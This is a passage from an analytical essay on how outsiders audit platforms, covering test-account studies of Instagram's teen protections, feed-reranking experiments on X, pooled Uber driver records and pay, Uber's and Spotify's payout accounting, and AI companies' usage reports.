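Meta called the report "dangerously misleading". Its spokesman said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive material, had fewer unwanted contacts and used the app less at night. That could be true even if every red rating is correct, because a flawed protection can still work some of the time. But testing whether the protections caused these differences would need the kind of comparison that only Meta can run.

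Daily Sabah's *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025), a Reuters story, also gives the testers some independent support. Instagram blocks searches for "skinny thighs", but Reuters reporters using a teenage account got anorexia-related content by leaving out the space. Reuters also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content.

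A later, larger test by the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, covered 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*, the test ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a nonprofit. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 features failed. Of those, 34 were broken (12 of them also hard to find), 8 worked but were hard to find, and the researchers couldn't trigger the other 9.

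Instagram's failure rate was 66%, according to Duffy's CNN story *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*. The new test covered 29 Instagram features, left out parental controls and used different criteria, so this figure doesn't show a lack of progress since 2025. One protection had clearly improved, since adults could no longer start a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow them. If the teenager wrote first, however, the adult could reply without restriction. The researchers and Meta agree that the feature works this way but disagree about whether it should. The researchers call it a weakness, while Meta replies that a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect.

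Meta's better objection is that some safety features may not have appeared because the tests didn't meet the conditions that trigger them. The researchers posted bullying comments between teenage accounts and didn't see the promised prompt to reconsider. Instagram answered that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. Repeating the test with accounts that don't follow each other would settle this. Meta also suggested that warning screens for sensitive posts may never have appeared because the feeds contained no such posts, which is hard to disprove from outside.

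### What simulated users can't show

Finding a failure is much stronger evidence than finding none, even when the test account is unusual. If a test finds no failure, the protection may work, the account may be too new, or the testers may have made too few attempts. Snapchat complained that the testers deliberately bypassed its protections, which it said typical users don't do. That is therefore a fair point about how often children come to harm, but a poor defence of a feature that is supposed to stop strangers.

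Test accounts can't measure how often harm happens, and Fairplay doesn't claim to have done so. Surveys of real teenagers can try to. In one that Time reported, nearly 60% of the young people who had received unwanted messages on Instagram said that some came from people they believed were adults. Meta called the survey "deeply subjective", and respondents can misjudge a stranger's age, but surveys can record teenagers' own experiences, which test accounts can't.

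Simulated users are also simpler than real ones. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used test accounts to study what happens when TikTok users signal that they aren't interested in a topic. Each account followed few topics and rejected them persistently. A real teenager might become interested in something new, and the researchers do not claim that real users would see the same effects. The single-interest accounts in the TikTok advertising audit have the same weakness, and three simulated teenagers are a very small sample, however carefully built.

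Platforms may also recognise the test accounts. Auditors can see a ban, but a shadow-banned account seems to work while the platform ignores or limits its activity, so the audit keeps collecting misleading data. To check for this, Mosnar and colleagues used data protection law to request the records TikTok held on their bots. The records suggested that in some of their scenarios the recommender may not have taken likes and follows into account. Following didn't seem to work on TikTok's website for ordinary accounts either, so bot detection can't be the whole explanation. An audit using such data could wrongly conclude that liking a video has little effect, when the likes simply hadn't been counted. If a company deliberately showed suspected testers a cleaner feed, the audit would make the platform look safer than it is.

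Findings go out of date as well. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits more than three years later. This took about nine person-months, much of it spent adapting to changes on the site. In one of the original studies, following an account had the most influence on the feed. In early 2025, watching a video had the most influence, and the effect grew with longer or repeated viewing. The results also depended on the topics chosen for the bots and on how the researchers measured personalisation, so the comparison over time is uncertain.

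### Changing the feeds of real people

Test accounts can show how a platform responds to a user, but bots have no emotions, so they can't show how the platform affects people, such as whether it makes them angry. Measuring those effects requires an experiment with real people that randomly selects whose feeds to change.

A browser extension lets researchers reorder a participant's feed without the platform's help. When the participant opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts X has sent and passes them to the researchers' server, which reorders them and sends them back. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social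 media feeds alters affective polarization*.

A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of a random group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

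Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Each interval comes close to zero, but the two experiments are more convincing together because they found effects of similar size in opposite directions.

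Participants were randomly assigned to feeds, and the control groups also had the extension, with the same three-second delay when the feed first loaded. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Because the control group saw X's own ranking, the comparison shows that X's feed left these users about two degrees colder towards their opponents than the same feed with hostile posts moved down. It doesn't show that X favours such posts, which test accounts are better suited to checking.

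The participants were all partisans who saw a fair amount of politics on X, and the final survey came a day after the experiment ended. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects survive in a longer and broader trial. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X together, for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence. So the effect on hostility seems to be real but small. (Google's Jigsaw unit,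 whose software scored posts for two of the five rankings, helped to fund those two.)

These extension experiments covered desktop browsers, not phone apps. Each extension changes one person's feed while everyone else posts as before, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted their rankings. An extension also can't restore posts that the platform never sent, so nobody can use one to turn off Instagram's teen filter and see what it was keeping out.

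### Legal risks for outside testers

Test accounts usually break a platform's terms of service, which tend to forbid false identities and automated data collection. A company's quickest response is to close the accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University, including Laura Edelson, who later worked on both tests of Instagram's teen tools. Volunteers had been using her team's browser extension to share the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a senior FTC official replied that the settlement allowed for good-faith research.

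American researchers also used to worry about prison, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, was among those who challenged the law in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The ruling dealt only with criminal liability under one statute, and other courts don't have to follow it, so Morosini and colleagues go too far when they cite it as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether restrictions in a contract can ever make access unauthorised.

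A company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors created false profiles. Researchers have done better when the lawsuit looked like retaliation. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for its reports on hate speech. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case as an attempt to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even researchers who win need time and lawyers, which a university may be able to afford but a small charity may not.

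Fraud law is a separate concern, since a test account works by deception. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) distinguishes studies that deceive a recommendation algorithm from those that deceive people. In a 2011 experiment that deceived people, 102 bots connected with more than eight thousand Facebook users who didn't know the accounts were fake. Research of that kind should go through ethical review, and researchers should tell the people involved the truth afterwards. The recent audits avoid deceiving people. Morosini and colleagues' agents posted nothing of their own, and a law clinic checked the plan.

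In the EU, Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits them to break TikTok's terms, because their research concerns a systemic risk. The provision requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on their sites. The European Commission enforced it in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. But the provision doesn't mention fake accounts, and a feed that TikTok assembles for one invented 16-year-old is not obviously public data.

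## Pooling workers' records to check pay

Test accounts are of little use for checking what drivers earn, because someone would have to do the driving. But drivers in the UK and the EU have a legal right to much of the evidence. Under data protection law, they can make a subject access request, which is a demand for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. One driver's file shows only what that driver earned, so checking a claim about Uber's drivers in general requires files from many drivers.

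### From access requests to a data set

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford pooled the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that helps people who work through apps get their data. Each driver authorised WIE to request and receive the records. These covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, with at least 100,000 in every year.

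Uber's reply to a single driver typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of its systems. To work out what the fields meant, the researchers used Uber's own guidance, compared the files with drivers' weekly earnings reports and asked the drivers. They then wrote a program to clean and join the tables. It ran on a dedicated laptop in WIE's office and removed names and email addresses before the data went to Oxford. Fifteen drivers attended a workshop and helped decide what to measure. Several wanted to know what passengers were paying, which Uber had stopped showing them.

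The records come from Uber's own systems and go back years before anyone planned the audit. But Uber controls what the files contain, and getting them can take a lawsuit. WIE brought one for dismissed drivers, and in April 2023 a Dutch court ruled that trade secrets don't justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Six months later it found that Uber had not complied and ordered €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Few academics could bring such a case alone, and Binns and colleagues advise other researchers to work with a specialist organisation.

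### Hourly pay and waiting time

To calculate hourly pay, the researchers added up all payments to and from a driver in a week and divided the total by the hours worked. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2021. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

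Fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by the summer. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose. The table compares the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation. Its last row can be calculated from the two above it.

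| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of working time spent on jobs | 60% | 53% | |

The fall from £22.20 to £19.06 is the study's best-known result. About four-fifths of that fall comes from extra waiting, and pay for time on a job hardly fell.

The size of the increase in waiting is less clear. Binns and colleagues found that time on jobs stayed stable. If so, the figures in the table mean that waiting rose by about a third. For a driver with 20 hours of jobs a week, that would be more than four extra hours. But the researchers give the increase since 2022 as "over 1 hour a week". Their graph shows hours per day, so they may have meant an hour a day. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

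The size of the fall in pay also depends on the inflation measure. The researchers used the Retail Prices Index, an older British index that was rising roughly two percentage points a year faster than the consumer price index at the time. With the consumer index, the fall in pay including waiting would still be large, at about 12%, but the fall excluding waiting would be only about 1%.

### Uber's cut

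After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' weekly reports stopped showing passengers' fares, and Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. The access requests still returned the fares, but the files had no trip number linking each fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers matched the two by time. They couldn't do this for February 2022 to February 2023 because the fare field had stopped showing what passengers paid. The 25% they use as a baseline therefore dates from at least a year before dynamic pricing.

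Under dynamic pricing, Uber's median cut was 29%, but its mean cut was still 25%. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), described a rise from around 25% to 29% without mentioning that the second figure was a median. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* repeated this description. Uber replied that the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, had "remained stable for several years".

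Both sides can be right. Suppose Uber's cut on five trips is 40%, 35%, 29%, 26% and −5%, the last being negative because Uber paid the driver more than the full fare. The median is 29% and the mean is 25%. Uber did lose money on some real trips, and these pull down the mean without much affecting the median. Even by the mean, only 46% of drivers kept 75% or more. Uber's share of all fares combined is a separate figure, which would be above 25% if Uber takes a larger percentage of expensive trips.

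On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare. The Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, collected individual accounts of similar trips. In Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a London driver called Mehmet describes a passenger who paid £25 for a trip that earned him £12.50. Unlike one driver's story, the pooled records show both that such trips happen and that they aren't typical. The records are less reliable on how often the extremes occur, because matching a fare to the wrong payment could falsely show a 60% cut or a loss, and Binns and colleagues give no error rate for their matching.

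Reuben Binns also told the BBC that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weak, because the graph behind it groups trips by Uber's cut, not by fare. Take four trips of equal length that combine a fare of £20 or £30 with driver pay of £12 or £18:

| Fare | Driver's pay | Uber's cut |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £18 | 10% |
| £20 | £12 | 40% |
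| £30 | £18 | 40% |
| £30 | £12 | 60% |

As Uber's cut rises from 10% to 60%, the fare rises and the driver's pay falls. But drivers average £15 at either fare, so they don't earn less when passengers pay more. Sorting the real trips by fare would show whether Binns is right.

The researchers also calculated how much Uber kept for each hour a driver worked on a trip, before deducting its other costs. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The paper doesn't say that these figures are adjusted for inflation, and British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods. Uber's commission was also still 20% in the first year of the earlier period. Together these could explain much of the increase, so the increase is poor evidence about dynamic pricing.

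### Differences between drivers

Average pay can fall because new drivers earn less than existing ones, even if nobody's pay changes. To rule this out, Binns and colleagues looked at 114 drivers with records for the full two years. Pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the group's average fell from £18.52 an hour to £17.07. The paper describes this £1.45 drop as larger than the drop across all drivers, which was £3.14. That would make sense if the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, in which case their average pay fell by more than £1.45 in real terms.

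The study also concludes that dynamic pricing made pay more unequal. The groups of 93 and 21 drivers earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay diverged afterwards. But the researchers formed the groups according to whose pay went up and whose went down, so a gap was bound to appear even if the changes were due to chance. A better test would compare the spread of pay across all 114 drivers before and after. The researchers found no differences in hours or experience that might explain who gained, but the drivers who gained tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered.

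Drivers at the workshop complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, which is far worse than guessing the average.

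Binns and colleagues take this as a sign that dynamic pricing had disrupted the old patterns. That may be part of the explanation, but a model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 on those from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on those from 2024. If the way Uber sets pay had changed completely, those older models should have failed too. A field that changed its meaning in 2022, as the fare field did, could also make a model like this fail. Models trained and tested on trips after the change did well, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns.

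### Testing the objections

Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". In its published replies, it didn't identify an error in the data or the method. It pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, which has no bearing on whether pay fell. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in pay* (2025), Uber also said that its UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. That total can grow while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or the same people drive for longer.

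Binns and colleagues themselves raise several better objections than Uber's. The drivers were volunteers, 258 out of about 100,000 in the UK, and people with a grievance may be more likely to join WIE's scheme. The researchers used only files that arrived from October 2023 onwards, by which time drivers knew how dynamic pricing had affected their pay. If those who had lost money were keener to get their records, the study exaggerates both the average fall and the ratio of 93 to 21. The sample was also young, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% of London's private-hire drivers. But a biased sample could hardly make a fixed commission appear to vary from trip to trip.

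WIE also has an interest in the result. It is leading a lawsuit in Amsterdam that relates to about 241,000 drivers, according to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. The claim alleges that Uber unlawfully used automated decisions to set pay and allocate work. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026) reports that Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations. Innsworth Capital, a commercial litigation funder, has agreed to finance the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider. The BBC says WIE commissioned the study, whereas the paper describes a partnership and lists an Oxford research programme as its funder. The researchers have published their code and data, so sceptics can rerun the analysis, and Uber could run it on all its drivers.

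Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a trip costs £20, Uber gives the passenger a £5 discount and the driver gets £15. Binns and colleagues would say Uber took 25%, because they treat the full price as the fare. Uber subtracts discounts from its cut, so the weekly summary it shows drivers would put its cut at zero. The researchers argue that the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth. That is defensible, but Uber's version better describes where the passenger's money went. Uber's summary also subtracts third-party fees, which the researchers couldn't link to particular trips.

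The hardest question is whether dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate its effect, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. Most of the fall came from longer waits between jobs, which depend heavily on how many drivers are competing. Drivers at the workshop said thousands of new drivers had joined, and one recalled that passengers "couldn't get a car before". If drivers were scarce in 2022, waiting times would probably have risen in 2023 under any pricing system. Dynamic pricing may still have contributed, for instance if higher fares put passengers off.

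Researchers could use the staggered rollout to separate the two. London switched in February 2023 and other places followed over the next few months, so drivers elsewhere could briefly serve as a comparison group. Uber hasn't published the regional dates, and most of the 258 drivers work in London, which may leave too few elsewhere for the comparison. The variable cut is easier to attribute to the new system, since varying the split between driver and company is part of how that system works.

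WIE itself makes a bolder claim, that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. TaxiPoint reports that WIE based this on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%. The drivers' own records don't support applying that rise to the UK, where the mean cut had stayed at 25%.

### FairFare and disclosure on every trip

No federal law gives American drivers the same right to their records. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe another way to pool them, which they designed with a drivers' union in Colorado. They first considered putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid, but union members warned that drivers could lose their accounts if passengers complained. Instead, drivers log in to Uber through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records, and Argyle passes their trip history to the researchers. To check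 the data, team members took rides with each other and compared Argyle's figures with what each of them saw in the app. FairFare covers only Uber because Argyle's data from Lyft didn't include what passengers paid.

The union recruited 45 drivers whose records covered 76,625 trips between 2017 and 2024, and Uber's average take rate on those trips was 30%. The rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. The 30% average isn't comparable with the British 25%, because Calacci and colleagues removed every trip on which Uber lost money. In the earlier example of five trips, removing the −5% trip would raise the mean from 25% to 32.5%.

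Uber took 30% of what passengers paid, and drivers received 55% before tips. On average, passengers paid $24.71, Uber took $7.44 and drivers received $13.60. The remaining $3.67 may include tips, which averaged $2.82, and items such as tolls and taxes. If the $24.71 does include tips, the tool's own formula, which subtracts them, gives a take rate of 34% on these averages.

Drivers' guesses were much less accurate. On average, they put Uber's cut at 55%, but their own records showed 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. The project deserves credit for publishing this result, which was awkward for its union partner. Calacci and colleagues found that extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber took 80% or more, were more useful to the campaign than averages. Readers who see a single outrageous fare in a campaign should therefore ask how many trips the campaigners had to choose from.

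The union used the data to argue for a state law, Senate Bill 24-75, which the governor signed in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hailing companies to show drivers and passengers, on a single screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips, so nobody has to match fares to payments by time. The law does not cap the take rate or set a minimum wage.

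Disclosure on every trip makes it easy to check one driver's share of one fare. But the two disclosed numbers don't separate Uber's cut from insurance and taxes, and they don't include waiting time. To check a claim about all drivers, someone still has to combine screens from many drivers, and the volunteers who supply them may not be representative. New York and Chicago avoid that problem by requiring companies to disclose trip data for public release, though Calacci and colleagues note that the data don't show which drivers work full-time.

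### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has concentrated on how platforms manage their workers. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, treats anyone whose work a platform controls as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. According to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive gives workers the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, add that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel to communicate. Such a channel could make it easier to recruit drivers for an audit.

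Neither account mentions a right to see what each passenger paid. A driver could learn that an algorithm sets pay and which factors it uses, and still not know how much of the fare Uber kept on a given trip. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*, platforms must tell national authorities how many people work through the platform and on what contractual terms. That would help establish how many drivers are competing for jobs, which the British study couldn't measure.

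Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. (Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three states, without Lithuania.) Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Drivers in the states that missed the deadline can still make subject access requests, because that right comes from data protection law.

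## Checking shares against accounts and payout reports

Outsiders can also check a platform's share without any driver's records, by dividing the revenue the company reports to investors by the total that customers paid and comparing the result with the company's claim. This method covers every trip instead of a volunteer sample, and investors can sue a company that misstates its revenue. But what counts as revenue depends on accounting rules, so the figure can change by a billion dollars without any change in what anyone is paid.

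### Uber's accounts

Uber (2026) reports revenue of $6.80 billion for Mobility, the part of its business that is mostly rides, on gross bookings of $26.39 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Gross bookings are the full price of all rides, including taxes, tolls and fees but not tips, before any discounts or refunds. Revenue was therefore 25.8% of gross bookings. A year earlier it was 30.7%, so it looks as if Uber cut its share by about five percentage points.

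Most of that drop comes from a change in bookkeeping. In places where Uber is responsible for providing the ride, it counts the whole fare as revenue and the driver's pay as a cost. Where it acts only as an agent between passenger and driver, it counts just what is left after paying the driver. For a £20 fare of which the driver gets £15, the two methods look like this:

| | Uber provides the ride | Uber is an agent |
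|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | £15 | £15 |
| Uber's revenue | £20 | £5 |
| Driver pay counted as a cost | £15 | £0 |
| Revenue as a share of the fare | 100% | 25% |
| Revenue minus that cost, as a share of the fare | 25% | 25% |

On 2 January 2026, Uber moved from the first column to the second in some British markets, which cut its revenue for the quarter by $1.0 billion. Adding that amount back to revenue brings the ratio to 29.5%, only about one point below the year before.

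Tax was a main reason for the switch. Large ride-hailing companies had used a scheme meant for tour operators, which let them pay VAT on their margin instead of the full fare. *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* (2026), a British government announcement, puts the typical effective rate under the scheme at 4% and confirms that these companies can no longer use it. Uber's UK general manager told TaxiPoint that almost every operator outside London was already an agent. According to DM News' *Uber changes driver terms outside London to confirm agent-only VAT model*, Uber still deducts its fee, plus VAT on the fee, and the driver still gets the rest.

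The last row of the table suggests a better ratio, because it comes out the same under both methods. This ratio can be calculated from Uber's filing, which lists the payments to drivers that Uber books as costs and the rider incentives that it books as marketing. Subtracting both from Mobility revenue leaves 22.3% of gross bookings in early 2025 and 21.0% in early 2026, so Uber's share seems to have fallen by about one point rather than five. Drivers may have received more, or riders may have had bigger discounts. Higher taxes, which count towards bookings, would also lower the share, as would faster growth in countries where Uber keeps less.

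An earlier change in the UK raised the global ratio instead. In March 2022 Uber became responsible for providing rides there, so it began counting whole British fares as revenue. Anyone who reads the ratio as Uber's commission will see a sharp increase around then. Worker Info Exchange's estimate of British drivers' losses relied on a similar rise, from 20% to 30%. The 30% is close to the 30.7% above, so it may come from Uber's accounts. If both percentages do, part of the estimated loss reflects the change in accounting.

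People can still disagree about what Uber "keeps", even using the better ratio. Of the 21.0%, about 13.3 points went on insurance, card fees, staff, advertising and other running costs, leaving an operating profit of 7.7% of bookings before central costs such as head-office staff. A critic can quote 25.8% and the company 7.7% from the same filing. The remaining 79% isn't all the drivers' share, because it also contains taxes, tolls and discounts. The numerator is also flawed because Mobility revenue includes some advertising income, which doesn't come from passengers.

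The most recent quarter shows how easily a headline figure can mislead. FinancialContent's *Uber (NYSE:UBER) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026) reports that Uber's revenue rose 9.6% on the year to $14.77 billion. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) reports that gross bookings rose 20% to $59.8 billion. Company-wide revenue therefore fell from 27.1% to 24.7% of gross bookings. If the British change removed about as much revenue as it did in the first quarter, it explains roughly 1.7 points of that 2.4-point fall.

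Growth in food delivery explains very little of the rest. Uber's revenue is a smaller share of bookings in delivery (19.5% in the first quarter) than in rides. *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026) reports that delivery bookings grew by 22% and ride bookings by 18%, a difference that changes the overall share by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Freight distorts the overall share more, because Uber counts nearly all freight bookings as revenue.

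These figures can test a claim about Uber's rides worldwide, but not Uber's statement to the BBC that the percentage it keeps from British drivers had been stable for years, because Uber reports gross bookings by line of business and revenue by region, with no separate figure for the UK. Gross bookings, the denominator, are also less trustworthy than revenue, the numerator. Uber decides what counts as gross bookings, while revenue has to follow accounting rules and an outside auditor signs off the annual figure.

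The total reveals little about how the money is spread between drivers. An overall cut of 21% could mean 21% on every trip, or 2% on half of the money and 40% on the other half. If Uber never lost money on a trip, trips on which it took half or more could make up at most 42% of bookings, because half of 42% is already 21%. Uber does lose money on some trips, so the share could be higher. Measuring the actual spread requires drivers' own records, as in the British study.

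### Spotify's royalty pool

Music streaming has the same structure, except that the platform publishes a yearly account of what it pays out. Spotify does not pay a fixed price per stream. For each country and month it sets aside part of its revenue for recordings, and divides that pool in proportion to streams. In simplified form, a rights holder receives

*P* = α × *R* × (*s* / *S*)

where *R* is the revenue, α is the share that goes into the pool, *s* is the rights holder's streams and *S* is all streams. Songwriters and their publishers are paid from separate royalties. The rights holder is usually a record label or a distributor, and it pays the artist whatever their contract says.

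Suppose two subscribers pay £10 each and 70% goes into the pool, making £14. One plays 90 tracks, all by the same singer, and the other plays 10 tracks, all by a local band. The singer's label gets £12.60 and the band's gets £1.40. If Spotify instead divided each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played, each label would get £7. Either way, Spotify could truthfully say it had paid out 70%.

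Spotify's rule changes have moved money within the pool like this. Since 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Spotify estimated that the rule affected about 0.5% of the pool, and it redirected that money to more popular tracks. Some musicians went from earning a little to earning nothing, but the total paid to the industry didn't change.

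In its yearly account, *Loud & Clear*, Spotify says that it pays out about two-thirds of its music revenue, and that it paid more than $11 billion for 2025. Its total revenue that year was about €17.2 billion, or roughly $19.4 billion at the average exchange rate, so the payout was about 57% of the total. For both percentages to be right, about $16.5 billion would have to count as music revenue, and the other $3 billion or so would have to come from things like podcasts and audiobooks. But Spotify's accounts divide revenue only into subscriptions and advertising, and a single subscription covers music, podcasts and audiobooks. How much of the subscription price counts as music revenue is a matter of judgement, so outsiders can confirm the 57% but not the two-thirds.

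How a streaming service classifies revenue can change what people earn, whereas at Uber the classification changed a ratio but not pay. In 2024 Spotify began treating its standard American subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which lowered the royalties it owed to songwriters and publishers. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects those royalties, sued. A federal judge dismissed its first complaint in January 2025, finding that the subscription qualified as a bundle.

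The edition of *Loud & Clear* covering 2024 also reports that nearly 1,500 artists each generated more than $1 million from Spotify. "Generated" here means the amount Spotify paid to rights holders for an artist's music, before the label took its share. An artist on a 20% royalty whose recordings generated $1 million would be due $200,000, but might receive none of it until the label had recovered its advance. Spotify doesn't know what most artists finally receive, because it isn't a party to their contracts.

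Rights holders can check more than the public can. Licences between labels and streaming services commonly include an audit right, which lets the label send an accountant to inspect the records behind its payments. The label can usually do this about once a year, for a limited number of past years, and must pay for it unless the accountant finds a large underpayment. The accountant can compare stream counts, revenue and deductions with the licence, which outside researchers cannot do. But the findings are normally confidential, and many disputes end in a private settlement, so an audit can recover one label's money without anyone else learning whether the fault affected other labels too.

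An individual artist has no such right against Spotify. Recording contracts often let the artist audit the label, which can be worthwhile for a star but costs more than most artists could hope to recover. Spotify shows artists their stream counts, so they can check whether the label's statement covers all their streams. To check Spotify's part of the calculation, they would also need the pool, the total number of streams and the licence terms, none of which they see. Some of the money isn't tied to particular streams. Spotify's 2011 contract with Sony Music, which The Verge published in 2015, provided for up to $42.5 million in advances and did not require Sony to share them with its artists.

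### AI companies' reports on use

AI has no fare or royalty pool to divide, and companies that claim broad benefits from their models mostly point to how people use them. Two of the largest have published detailed studies of this use. Anthropic has issued several editions of its Economic Index since February 2025. OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, the Harvard economist David Deming and colleagues.

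Both companies take a random sample of conversations and have a language model sort them. For the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its Claude app and a million records from business customers who connect to the model through their own software. Claude matched each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the work done in each occupation. It also classified whether the person was delegating the task, which Anthropic calls automation, or working through it with the model, which Anthropic calls augmentation. In the app, 52% of conversations were classified as augmentation and 45% as automation.

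OpenAI's sample came from ChatGPT's consumer plans and left out business accounts, people who gave their age as under 18 and those who had opted out of having their chats used for training. A model classified the messages, and no researcher read them. To check the labelling, the researchers compared the model's classifications with human ones on a public set of chatbot conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The sample probably understates how common work use is across all of OpenAI's products, because it leaves out business accounts.

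Neither company releases the conversations, for good privacy reasons. Anthropic publishes a data set of totals by task and by place, leaving out groups that are too small, and OpenAI published its results and the instructions it gave the classifying model. Outsiders can redo Anthropic's arithmetic and try OpenAI's instructions on other chats, but they can't draw a new sample or find out how often the model mislabelled the original conversations. The percentages are also shares of conversations or messages, so a few heavy users can affect them more than many light users.

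A larger problem is that usage data don't measure who gains. Suppose a freelance translator charges £200 for a job that used to take four hours and now takes two with ChatGPT. If the fee stays the same, the translator gains two hours. If the client finds out and cuts the fee to £100, the client gains £100. If the translator works through an agency, the agency could pay the translator £100, still charge the client £200 and keep the difference. The conversation with ChatGPT would be identical in all three cases, so both companies would classify it the same way each time.

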